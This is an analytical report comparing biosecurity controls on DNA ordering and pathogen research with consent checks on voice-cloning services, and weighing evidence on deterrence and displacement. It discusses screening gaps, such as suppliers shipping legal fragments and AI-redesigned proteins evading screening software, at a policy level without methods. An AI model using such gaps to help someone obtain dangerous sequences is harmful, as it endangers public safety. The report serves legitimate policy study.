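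The suppliers did not break the law, because American rules control complete dangerous sequences but not the pieces in these orders. Several consortium members said afterwards that their software had detected the sequences, and that they had shipped the pieces because each was legal and harmless on its own. The test therefore cannot show how often the software failed and how often a company ignored it. The difference matters because better software would not stop a supplier from shipping flagged orders.

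The result is also weak evidence of how close anyone came to causing harm. Making an infectious virus requires further difficult work, and Edison and colleagues think the 1918 strain is unlikely to cause a pandemic today because many people have some immunity to related strains. The test is several years old, and some suppliers may have improved since. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a more recent roadmap from an American policy institute, reports that staff had a short piece of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions. That was a single order, but it suggests that the problem persists.

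Several suppliers told Edison and colleagues that they could not ask for more evidence without losing customers to less cautious companies. This displacement of legitimate business discourages companies from being the first to tighten their checks. There is some evidence from France that a rule that applies to every supplier can change this. After the French government publicised controls on certain pieces of dangerous DNA in 2024, more suppliers that served French researchers adopted screening tools, including some that had earlier declined free ones. Edison and colleagues give no figures for the increase.

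### A flaw found and repaired before publication

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft noticed that software for screening DNA orders often missed AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Software that looks for similarity to known threats can overlook a protein that does the same job but has a different sequence.

The researchers disclosed the flaw as is customary in computer security. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that they first contacted the consortium and biosecurity experts in federal agencies, then helped write patches, and only then made the flaw public. Wittmann and colleagues published the study in *Science* in October 2025. According to The Paraphrase Project, Microsoft's summary, they tested and improved the software with four commercial DNA companies.

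Before the repair, one tool missed more than three quarters of the redesigned proteins, according to *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news report on the study. Afterwards, the updated tools caught on average about 97% of the designs that the researchers considered most likely to work. The repair was clearly a large improvement, but subtracting one figure from the other would exaggerate it, because the first comes from the weakest tool, the second is an average, and they cover different sets of designs.

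All the designs existed only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have worked. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) investigated this with harmless proteins in a laboratory and concluded that AI tools could not yet reliably redesign a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. Design tools have improved since, so suppliers will need to repeat such tests.

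Publishing the full study could have shown readers which designs the software still missed, so *Science* published the findings and IBBIS took charge of the sensitive data and code. IBBIS sorts the material by hazard, and applicants must explain who they are and why they need it before experts decide on their request. The H5N1 board recommended this kind of managed access in 2011 but could not arrange it. It was possible this time because an organisation was ready to run it and the researchers planned it before publication. Tessa Alexanian, who works at IBBIS, helped write the paper, so IBBIS is not a complete outsider and might find it harder than an independent committee would to refuse a colleague's request.

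### Why a test cannot count prevented misuse

Testers send a supplier requests that it should refuse and measure the share it blocks. As in the earlier example of displacement, the number of misuses prevented also depends on how many people try and how many of those blocked succeed elsewhere, which these tests don't measure. The share blocked may also differ for real fraudsters, who may be more or less persistent than a consumer organisation's staff.

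A test also misses people who never place an order because they expect a refusal. In most years, perhaps nobody tries to order dangerous DNA, so good screening could prevent nothing for a long time and still be worth having. Companies could supply some of the missing numbers, and the figures Hassan requested would help estimate how many people attempt misuse. Companies rarely learn where rejected customers go, so the figures would not include that.

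Tests are most useful for showing where a check fails. The orders to 38 DNA suppliers drew attention to a gap in the law, and the reading at Speechify showed that its consent check did not verify anything. Before such tests, regulators had to rely on the suppliers' own claims. According to EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, a US executive order acknowledged that there was no way to assess how well DNA screening performed.

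### How the two gates compare

| | Voice cloning | DNA made to order |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Many hosted services, plus anyone who shares an open model | More than 700 known companies |
| Shared standards | Each service chooses its own consent check | A consortium protocol, an ISO standard and common test sets, mostly voluntary |
| Making it at home | A laptop or phone is enough | Possible with a benchtop machine, but it takes equipment and skill |
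| Repairing a flaw | Each service fixes its own check, and open copies stay unchanged | Shared software can bring a fix to many suppliers, but not to those that do not screen |

The number of suppliers matters because a refused customer can try others and needs only one to accept, just as one release is enough to make a model public. Suppliers that use the same software and rules would tend to refuse the same requests, which would make trying another supplier less useful, but they would also tend to miss the same harmful requests.

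Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of known DNA suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Many of the others operate in countries whose governments have not considered the issue, so these suppliers may be easier to persuade than companies that oppose screening. Edison and colleagues did not test any Chinese suppliers, which by one estimate account for 40% of the world market.

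DNA screening has more to gain from a common rule than voice consent checks do. If all 700 companies screened well, anyone they refused would need a machine, chemicals and considerable skill to make the DNA themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that benchtop machines are becoming more common, so their manufacturers would have to build in screening too. Even if every hosted voice service required a live reading, a refused customer could download a model the same evening. The consent checks would still protect people from impostors who use whatever tool is easiest, and would stop fraudsters from using one service to pass another's check.

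## Biosecurity rules and what research records show of their effects

The American government has tried to control who may keep dangerous pathogens and which experiments it funds. These controls apply earlier than DNA-order screening, which can stop a single purchase. Some of the rules are more than twenty years old, and scientists publish much of their work, so researchers can check what happened to research after the rules took effect.

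### American rules from 1996 to 2025

In 1996 Congress told the health department to list the pathogens and toxins that terrorists might use, known as select agents, and to regulate their transport. The National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations* explains that two laws passed after the anthrax letters, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, added limits on possession and use. These laws apply regardless of who funds the research, whereas later policies mostly attach conditions to federal funding.

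| Date | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Dual-use policy for agencies | Made agencies look for dual-use research of concern among the projects they funded |
| September 2014 | Dual-use policy for institutions | Made universities and other recipients review their own projects |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | Funding pause | Stopped new money for certain gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS |
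| 2017 | Framework for pandemic pathogens | Added a review before agencies funded work that could make such pathogens more dangerous |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Replaced the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017, and covered many more pathogens and experiments |
| May 2025 | Executive order | Suspended some projects and ordered a new policy |

The first of these policies appeared during the H5N1 dispute. Federal Register (2014) describes the 2014 institutional policy as a complement to the first, covering the same research at the institutions that carried it out. The funding pause followed accidents with pathogens at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall called the pause "a knee-jerk reaction", according to Scientific American.

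The 2024 policy responded to COVID-19 and to concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). COGR, an association of research universities, expected the policy to place substantial new burdens on researchers and reviewers.

That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime. The replacement arrived in July 2026, more than ten months late.

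The government introduced four measures between 2012 and 2017, which makes it hard to measure the effect of any one of them. A drop in flu research during those years could have come from any of the four, or from scientists expecting the next one.

### What the July 2026 policy covers

The 2026 policy divides the research it covers into four categories.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
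| Research that could potentially have one of the seven listed outcomes | Allowed after an independent body has checked that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad with an institution or person of concern | Banned |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work |

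Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier oversight relied on a limited list of pathogens. The new policy can cover research on any biological agent, depending on what the experiment could lead to. This includes mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Research has the potential for an outcome listed in the policy if experts would expect that outcome with more than a trivial likelihood. Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count.

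The definition also requires serious harm to society, which could be a surge in hospital admissions or a loss of farm exports. This harm can include the spread of dangerous information, so a project could lose funding partly because of what its results would teach other people, long before a journal received them.

Lead scientists first classify their own projects and sign a statement. If a project might be dangerous and an agency is considering funding it, the scientist and the institution's review panel must write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for following the rules. A single national review body then has 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in urgent cases such as a declared health emergency.

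The funding agencies set up this body and its members include government officials, although the policy calls it independent. It is independent of the agency that wants to fund a particular project, but that agency still makes the decision.

The system depends heavily on the scientists' own statements. Each year, the review body may audit at most 25% of the statements that a project is harmless. Penalties may partly make up for the limited auditing. Grant recipients must accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, so anyone who lies about it could face a claim under the False Claims Act.

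Under the White House policy on high-risk life sciences research, scientists may still use federal money to build software that designs new pathogens, unless the work involves an entity of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a group of agencies will monitor work combining AI and biology. A team that cannot get funding to make a mutant virus could therefore get funding to predict its properties on a computer. Working only on a computer removes the risk of a laboratory accident, but it could still produce information that helps someone else make the virus.

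An institution that receives federal life-science money must check all its research, including projects funded by others. The United States Government "strongly encourages" such institutions to plan how they would stop dangerous work that others fund, but does not require them to. It encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal money later. A company that recreated an extinct virus with its own money, as Tonix did with horsepox, would still not violate this policy.

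Security review by journals remains voluntary, but agencies can require scientists they fund to inform the publisher before submitting a paper. Privately funded scientists would have no such duty.

### The arguments over the policy

The United States government's main argument for a ban is that the benefits of some research never outweigh the risks. The government also presents the policy as one clear standard replacing several complex and subjective ones, and hopes it will restore public trust. *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, emphasises independent assessment. Agencies previously reviewed projects they themselves wanted to fund, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

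Many scientists doubt that the standard is clear. Marc Lipsitch of Stanford University has long wanted stricter controls on risky pathogen research, but he thinks the possible ways of applying this policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall argues that the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute.

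The American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another oversight committee would fill.

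Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the definition bans some tuberculosis experiments. A laboratory that studies how the tuberculosis bacterium becomes resistant to a drug may create a resistant strain, which is one of the seven outcomes. But tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so the strain might not threaten society enough to meet the rest of the definition. Scientists who cannot predict the decision may avoid the subject, and records of refused grants would not include them.

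Guidance from the agencies could settle many of these cases. The policy gave them until 18 October 2026 to set up the national review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Harvard Medical School's list of policy changes, with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for guidance on this policy. NIH had published guidance on a related policy, DNA-order screening, three days earlier.

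### Telling less research from research elsewhere

Biosecurity rules may lead scientists to do less of a certain kind of research, lead them to do it elsewhere, or reduce its misuse. These effects need separate evidence, but supporters and critics of the rules often treat them as one.

| Result | Evidence for it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Less research | Fewer papers, projects or authors worldwide than expected | A change in funding at the same time |
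| Research elsewhere | More work abroad or with private money than expected | Growth that would have happened anyway |
| Less misuse | Fewer thefts, attempts or attacks | Events too rare or too secret to count |

Suppose that American laboratories publish 60 papers a year on a pathogen and foreign ones publish 40. After a new rule, the American figure falls to 40 and the foreign one rises to 55. If foreign laboratories would have reached 50 papers without the rule, at most five of the 20 lost American papers moved abroad and the rest disappeared, even though the foreign figure rose by 15. Publication counts for a similar pathogen that the rule does not cover can help researchers estimate what would have happened without it.

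### The two funding pauses

The 2014 pause stopped about 20 projects, and NIH later exempted fewer than half of them. The suspensions that began in 2025 affected more. In June 2025, NIH ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign groups in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended other such work. In September 2026, 虎嗅网 reported that 40 projects were still on hold. About half were on tuberculosis, and some involved antibody research with no direct connection to making a pathogen more dangerous.

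The figure of 40 is a poor guide to how many projects were dangerous. NIH's infectious-disease institute first listed every project that might fall under the executive order, and its staff then removed those they judged to be outside the definition. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the removals inappropriate because the order required the institute to submit all the projects. Leadership ordered a temporary pause for the full list, including some projects that may turn out to be entirely acceptable.

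NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every flagged project on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. A delay of more than a year can end a project even if reviewers eventually approve it, because staff leave for other jobs and samples or animals may not last. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so losing research on it could do considerable harm.

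Neither count shows what happened to the paused work. A scientist whose project is on hold can wait or change subject, which reduces research, or can find a private funder or let a foreign partner continue, which displaces it. Following each scientist's later grants and papers could distinguish these outcomes, but there appears to be no such published follow-up for either pause.

### Anthrax and Ebola papers before and after the laws

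There is better evidence on the effects of the select-agent laws. According to *Pathogen Security*, Casadevall and David Relman had warned that such rules might hinder research on treatments and vaccines and leave society more vulnerable. In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues looked for this kind of harm to research by comparing papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus published before and after the laws. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and is not a select agent.

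They counted papers and authors each year, measured how quickly new authors entered the field, and mapped which organisations published together.

The field grew after 2002, with more papers and more authors, and new authors kept arriving. More organisations took part, and they worked together more. Work did not become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access to the pathogens, although the researchers had expected it to. Authors entered and left the field at a higher rate than before, which was not true of *Klebsiella* research.

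This is strong evidence against the claim that the laws caused research on these pathogens to collapse. It is much weaker evidence that the laws did no harm, because the government greatly increased funding at the same time, and that money might have produced far more research without them.

Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterwards. The average cost of a paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000. Casman put the increase at roughly fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola.

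Scientists said the rules took time and money. They had to record exact volumes when moving samples between containers, and pay for guards, cameras and walls. Some thought their work took twice as long. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an army laboratory, recalled that clearance for the highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998, but that by 2010 it took six to nine months just to enter the laboratory where new staff trained to work there.

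However, the laws probably did not cause the whole increase. If the number of anthrax papers grew while the number per $1 million fell from 17 to three, funding must have grown more than fivefold. Growth that fast would probably have reduced the number of papers per dollar under any rules. Agencies may have spent part of the money on new buildings or vaccine development, which produce few papers, and newcomers needed time to learn the work.

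Anthrax and Ebola were both select agents under the same laws, but the cost of a paper rose much more for anthrax, which also suggests a cause other than the laws. Much of the new money may have gone to anthrax because of the letters. Ebola scientists already worked in highly secure laboratories, so the laws may also have added less to their costs. The fivefold figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the laws' effect on anthrax research than as an estimate of it.

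**Work with foreign scientists.** Grant reports that American laboratories working on anthrax or Ebola collaborated less with foreign ones after the laws, but the detailed results are more mixed. Papers written jointly by American and foreign authors increased for Ebola and decreased for anthrax, though the anthrax decrease occurred only in research that did not require live, dangerous bacteria. American teams dropped some foreign institutions and worked more closely with others.

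That decrease is odd, because the laws put the tightest limits on work with live, dangerous bacteria. Teams may have avoided foreign partners out of caution, even where the rules allowed them, and may also have needed them less once American funding was plentiful. The rules did obstruct some exchanges, and other countries adopted similar rules. Hensley had been trying for nine months to get a virus sample from Germany, taken from an American soldier who had died of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever.

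When an American team drops a foreign partner, that partner may continue alone, find someone else or stop. A decline in joint papers therefore does not show that research moved abroad. If the partner continued, alone or with someone else, the work would appear in papers without an American author, which a count of joint papers leaves out. To measure displacement, researchers would have to compare the number of those papers with the number expected from earlier growth.

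The complaints about paperwork have a similar gap, because the two scientists Grant quotes, Hensley and the anthrax specialist Martin Hugh-Jones, had stayed in the field. The higher turnover of authors suggests that many others left. A survey of those who left could establish how many changed plans because of the rules, and whether they took their work to another country or switched to a less regulated pathogen.

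### Manuscripts and preprints

Journals have rejected too few papers on security grounds for anyone to study what publication rules stop. The horsepox paper is unusual because outsiders know which journals declined it and where it went next.

Journals could learn more by asking every author about security reviews. Between 2017 and 2019, several tested a form that asked authors to disclose any dual-use oversight. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, describe its main weakness: authors answered in a free-text box and did not have to explain how anyone had assessed the risks. Authors can also avoid a strict journal by posting a preprint, which readers can see before peer review.

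Sharma and colleagues looked for sensitive material on bioRxiv, the main preprint site for biology. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous agents, certain techniques and policy terms, which narrowed the set to 2,361. They gave the 1,000 most recent of these to the language model GPT-4.1, which scored each from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as signs of increased harm or pandemic potential. The model repeated the task three times, and the researchers flagged any preprint that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

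The method flagged 232 of 1,000 preprints that had passed the keyword search. Of these 232, 114 met at least one of the nine criteria for dual-use research of concern, and 142 met at least one of the three for pandemic pathogens. If the other preprints that passed the search were similar, the method would flag about 550 in all, or 1% of the original 52,713.

The method can at least tell relevant papers from irrelevant ones. GPT-4.1 gave the 1,000 preprints an average score of 1.16, compared with 0.02 for biology preprints that the keyword search had excluded. But a second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same 1,000 an average of only 0.19, so the number of flagged preprints depends heavily on which model does the scoring. GPT-4.1's scores also varied between runs, and on nine of the 17 criteria their consistency was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Sharma and colleagues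 have not had human experts check the results on a large scale.

A high score also does not mean that a preprint is dangerous. The method flagged one preprint about how bat coronaviruses might spread to people, which health officials need to know. The researchers read only titles and abstracts, but someone trying to repeat an experiment would need the methods.

The study roughly estimates how much sensitive-looking biology is openly available, but not how much moved to bioRxiv to avoid a journal's review. Most authors post preprints to share results quickly. To detect displacement, researchers would need to compare preprints from before and after journals tightened their rules, or trace rejected manuscripts that later appeared online.

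### Why papers cannot measure misuse

None of these records counts attempts to make or steal a weapon. After 2002, more people published research on anthrax and Ebola, and higher turnover meant that more people had worked with these pathogens at some point. This suggests that more people had dangerous skills, although a fall in publications, where it occurs, could mean that fewer people have them.

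The number of people with access to dangerous pathogens matters because the FBI blamed the anthrax letters on a government scientist. If that number doubles, background checks must halve the average risk from each person to keep the total risk the same. Biosecurity laws may have reduced the average risk by that much or more, but publication records cannot show whether they did. Records of refused clearances, missing samples and thefts would be more useful, though they would omit people whom the checks had discouraged from applying.

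Gain-of-function rules aim to prevent accidents as well as misuse. If a laboratory cancels an experiment that would have made a virus more transmissible, that virus cannot escape from it. The benefit disappears if a less careful laboratory does the work instead. Suppose one in four cancelled projects restarts in a place where an accident is five times as likely. The total risk of an accident would then rise by a quarter, even though three quarters of the research had stopped.

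Sharma and colleagues report that fewer than 25 countries formally oversee dual-use research of concern, so places without such oversight may not be hard to find. The 2026 policy partly addresses this by barring American funding for foreign laboratories with inadequate oversight, but other governments and private funders can still pay them.

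## Records of voice-cloning misuse and of where users went

The effects of controls on voice cloning are hard to measure, even though impersonation fraud, unlike biological attacks, is reported often enough to count. The main American statistics do not separate fraud that used a cloned voice from fraud that did not. Most records of individual incidents also omit the tool used, which makes it hard to tell whether a control reduced misuse or moved it.

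### What the official figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints to the agency's internet crime centre in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI gave 22,364 of these complaints a new label, "AI related". They accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of all losses.

The label means only that a complaint mentions AI, so it covers chatbot-written messages, invented profiles and fake videos as well as cloned voices. Investment scams make up 71% of the labelled losses. Criminals often use AI in these scams to write to thousands of people at once, though some also fake the voice of a celebrity or a chief executive.

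| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses labelled "AI related" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

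Victims lost just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble. This is the closest available figure for losses to voice cloning. The FBI describes voice cloning as the method but does not make clear whether every case involved it. Even if every case did, these scams would account for about 0.02% of reported losses.

The true figure is probably higher, because a victim who believed the voice was real has no reason to mention AI in a complaint. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams do not realise how much AI was involved. But a victim who has read about voice cloning may also blame it for a call from a skilled human mimic.

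Some of the labelled fraud also falls outside this comparison's definition of voice cloning. Senator Hassan's letters to cloning companies (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) quote an FBI agent on criminals who pose as a romantic partner and "use AI to disguise their voice". A disguised voice need not copy anyone, so checking the speaker's consent would not stop this kind of fraud.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no separate figure for voice-cloning scams. People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, almost 20% more than in 2024 (FTC, 2026). These scams came through text, telephone, email, social media and other channels. In a consumer alert, the FTC (2026) said that reports of government imposters had risen by 40%, partly because of text messages demanding payment for road tolls. The $3.5 billion includes losses to those texts, so it does not measure losses to voice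 cloning alone.

These figures mostly describe fraud against Americans. The FBI received complaints from more than 200 other countries in 2025, but those complaints accounted for less than 8% of the losses. Most victims abroad presumably complain to their own police.

### Why the trends are unreliable

*The Rising Scam Economy* (FTC, 2026) cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints. The FTC estimates that fraud could have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, almost 16 times the losses they reported.

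When so few people complain, a small change in the share who do can look like a large change in crime. If that share rose from 4.8% to 6%, complaints would rise by 25% without any additional fraud. Reported fraud losses did rise by about 25% between 2024 and 2025. Greater willingness to complain probably does not explain the whole increase, because the FTC attributes the longer upward trend largely to people who lost $100,000 or more. The trend is also a poor measure of voice-cloning fraud, because about half of reported losses in 2025 came from investment scams.

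The FBI introduced its AI label in 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. It also assigns each complaint to a single type of crime. A call in the cloned voice of a bank employee could count as phishing or as technical support fraud, depending on how the victim describes it and how an analyst reads the description. The FBI's breakdown by type covers only about 13,500 AI-related complaints, which leaves roughly 8,900 with no type listed.

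The two agencies also report different growth rates for the same crime. The FBI reported that losses to government impersonators rose by 97% between 2024 and 2025, from $406 million to $798 million, while the FTC reported a 17% rise, from $789 million to $920 million. The FBI's complaint centre contributes to the FTC's database, so the agencies must count or classify these cases differently. A researcher could use the FBI's figures to argue that impersonation had surged after a new model came out, or the FTC's to argue that it had not.

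### The V.O.I.C.E. study

Fraud statistics also leave out harms that cost the victim no money. In *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) collected a wider range of cases by combining three kinds of material. (This is a different team from the one that scored biology preprints.)

| Material | Amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI incident databases, plus FTC and FBI reports | 569 incidents | Favors cases that reached the press or the authorities |
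| Reddit | 2,221 posts and comments | Includes opinions and worries as well as events |
| Reports made directly to the researchers | 1,067 reports from 187 people | Includes harms that people only suspected or feared |

The general public was the largest group of victims in the 569 incidents, with 235. High-profile people such as politicians accounted for 150, celebrities for 112 and voice actors for 61, with some overlap. Voice actors made up a larger share of the people who reported directly, at 96 of 187. Those 187 people made 1,067 reports, an average of almost six each, so the number of reports should not be read as the number of victims.

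Sharma and colleagues sorted the material into 82 risks under six headings: privacy and safety, authentication and espionage, information accuracy, individual rights and labor, platform governance, and psychological and social harm. In one case, police in Maryland arrested a school's athletic director on suspicion of faking racist remarks in the principal's voice. A fraud statistic would not include this case because nobody lost money to a scam.

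Many of the voice actors' complaints were about companies. One actress said that a game studio had cloned her voice to fix some lines instead of hiring her for another session. A service that required a live reading would have alerted her, but an open model would not. Other actors now refuse long auditions because they suspect the client wants training data.

The study names several hosted services in connection with unauthorised uses, including ElevenLabs, Uberduck, Replica Studios and Jammable, but most of the incidents involved what it calls "unknown deepfake technology". Sharma and colleagues link this to anonymous, unregulated platforms that help offenders avoid being identified. That may be right, but an unknown tool could also be a well-known hosted service if nobody checked which tool was used. Famous companies are easier to recognise and more interesting to journalists, so the records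 probably overstate the named services' share of misuse.

Sharma and colleagues do not claim to measure how common or severe these harms are, or what causes them. Their study is good evidence that misuse takes many forms, but it cannot show whether any of them became less common when a service tightened its rules.

It does identify underground markets as one place where a refused customer could go. Sellers there charge between $300 and $20,000 a minute for high-quality fake media. Few people would pay that much for a short voice clip, when the man who made the fake Biden recording charged $150.

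### The New Hampshire robocall

That recording led to the best-documented case of misuse of a cloned voice, which offers a test of whether a hosted service's records deter people. Two days before New Hampshire's primary on 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, using his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey". Prosecutors alleged that the message suggested people who voted in the primary would be unable to vote in November. Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the political consultant Steve Kramer admitted to orchestrating the calls.

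In February 2024 a street magician revealed that Kramer had hired him to make the audio, according to what appears to be a public-radio report reposted by Evotek. ElevenLabs, whose tool the magician had used, suspended the account responsible.

The telephone companies settled first. WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024) reports that Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay a $1 million fine. The League of Women Voters and three voters had sued Kramer, Lingo and two other companies involved in the calls. The US District Court in New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) lists claims under the Voting Rights Act, the law on automated calls and the state's election laws. In May 2025 the court approved an agreement with the two other companies, according to the League's *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement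 To Protect Citizens* (2025).

In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges, as reported in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate.

The civil case ended on 21 November 2025 with a judgment against Kramer. The Center Square reports that the judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of the three voters. He lost by default because he never appeared in court, so the evidence was not contested. Kramer told reporters he would not pay the $22,500 total, and according to Insurance Journal (2025) he has also refused to pay the $6 million fine from the Federal Communications Commission.

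ElevenLabs' paid accounts and records did not deter the magician, who could have used an open model instead. He may not have thought about being traced, or may not have expected the job to cause trouble. We cannot tell from one case how many people the records deterred, because those people made no calls.

The case is also weaker evidence for traceability than it seems, because it does not show that investigators needed ElevenLabs' records to find Kramer. Those records could lead them to an account, but Kramer, who planned the calls, was a client of the magician who made the audio. The magician's public statement connected the two. Investigators could also start from the telephone companies that carried the calls, whatever tool had produced the voice.

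Kramer refuses to pay his fines, so being identified has hurt him less than their size suggests. Penalties probably give the telephone companies a stronger reason to be careful, because they have a business to protect. Hosted cloning services do too, which is one argument for placing duties on them even when their records don't deter misuse.

### Singing-voice models on AI Hub and Uberduck

Sites where people share voice models show more directly where users go. In *DeepDrake ft. BTS-GAN and TayloRVC*, Feffer, Lipton and Donahue counted the models of musicians' voices on two such sites, AI Hub and Uberduck, on 31 May 2023. AI Hub was a community on the chat platform Discord where volunteers trained and shared models. Uberduck was a company's website and required less technical skill.

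AI Hub had models of nearly 400 artists, and Uberduck had models of more than 50. AI Hub's members posted over 100 models in each of the first four weeks of that month. Some artists had several models, and Michael Jackson had ten, because users tried different training methods or wanted a singer's voice from a particular period. Training a model took only minutes of recordings and an ordinary computer.

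These numbers show how much volunteers can supply without any company's help. They do not show displacement, because Feffer and colleagues looked at each site on a single day and did not ask where its users had come from. ElevenLabs had restricted free cloning four months earlier, but many people on AI Hub wanted something different. They made songs by converting their own singing into a star's voice, and would probably have used AI Hub whatever ElevenLabs did. Feffer and colleagues also counted models, not the songs made with them, so a popular model counts the same as one nobody used.

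Repeated counts would be much more informative. If Uberduck removed some artists' voices, researchers could check whether new models of those artists appeared on AI Hub faster than new models of artists Uberduck kept.

### What happened when Civitai banned models of real people

In a similar case involving images, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. People had used such models to make sexual images of women without their consent. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 of these models.

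404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face. Civitai had given uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and users organised on Discord to save copies. They used software that moved files in batches to post more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The copies had names such as "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching for a celebrity. A separate website matched each deleted model to its new address.

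About one in ten deleted models had therefore reappeared on a single site. This is a minimum estimate of displacement, since people may also have kept copies on their own computers or posted them elsewhere. But the ban also made access harder for casual users, who now needed to know about the separate website. The count covers model files, not the images made with them, so it doesn't measure how much the abuse fell. The remaining abuse was harder for outsiders to notice, because visitors to Hugging Face could no longer tell whom a model imitated.

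404 Media could trace the copies because the researchers had recorded each deleted file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. An identical copy has the same hash even if someone renames it or posts it elsewhere. Researchers could use the same method to follow voice models after a ban, although even a slight change to a file gives it a new hash.

A similar ban on models of individual voices would probably achieve less, because a general cloning model and a short clip can replace a ready-made model of a singer. Deleting the general models is also difficult, as the VibeVoice case showed. Civitai's advance notice gave users a chance to copy what the site was about to delete, and that timing may be the most useful lesson from the case.

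Offenders could also move to a less careful hosted service. Speechify would be a candidate if the Consumer Federation of America is right, in its *CFA Complaint Against Speechify for Facilitating AI Voice Cloning Impersonation Scams* (2026), that the service has virtually no meaningful safeguards. Records of offenders actually switching would be much stronger evidence, but we can't get them from the V.O.I.C.E. data because the tool is unidentified in most of its incidents.

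### The comparison that would show an effect

As with the rules on pathogen research, researchers measuring the effect of a rule on voice cloning must estimate what would have happened without it, both for the tools it covers and for those it does not. Suppose a country requires hosted services to demand a live reading from the speaker, and investigators can identify the tool behind every harmful clip. Similar frauds that use no cloned voice grow by 30% over the study period, so the researchers assume that cloned-voice misuse would have grown by the same percentage without the rule.

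| Harmful clips a month | Before the rule | Expected without the rule | Observed after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered by the rule | 200 | 260 | 120 |
| All other tools | 100 | 130 | 170 |
| Total | 300 | 390 | 290 |

The total fell only from 300 to 290 clips a month, but it would have reached 390 without the rule, so the rule prevented 100 clips a month. The covered services produced 140 fewer than expected and the other tools 40 more, which suggests that 40 clips a month moved to the other tools.

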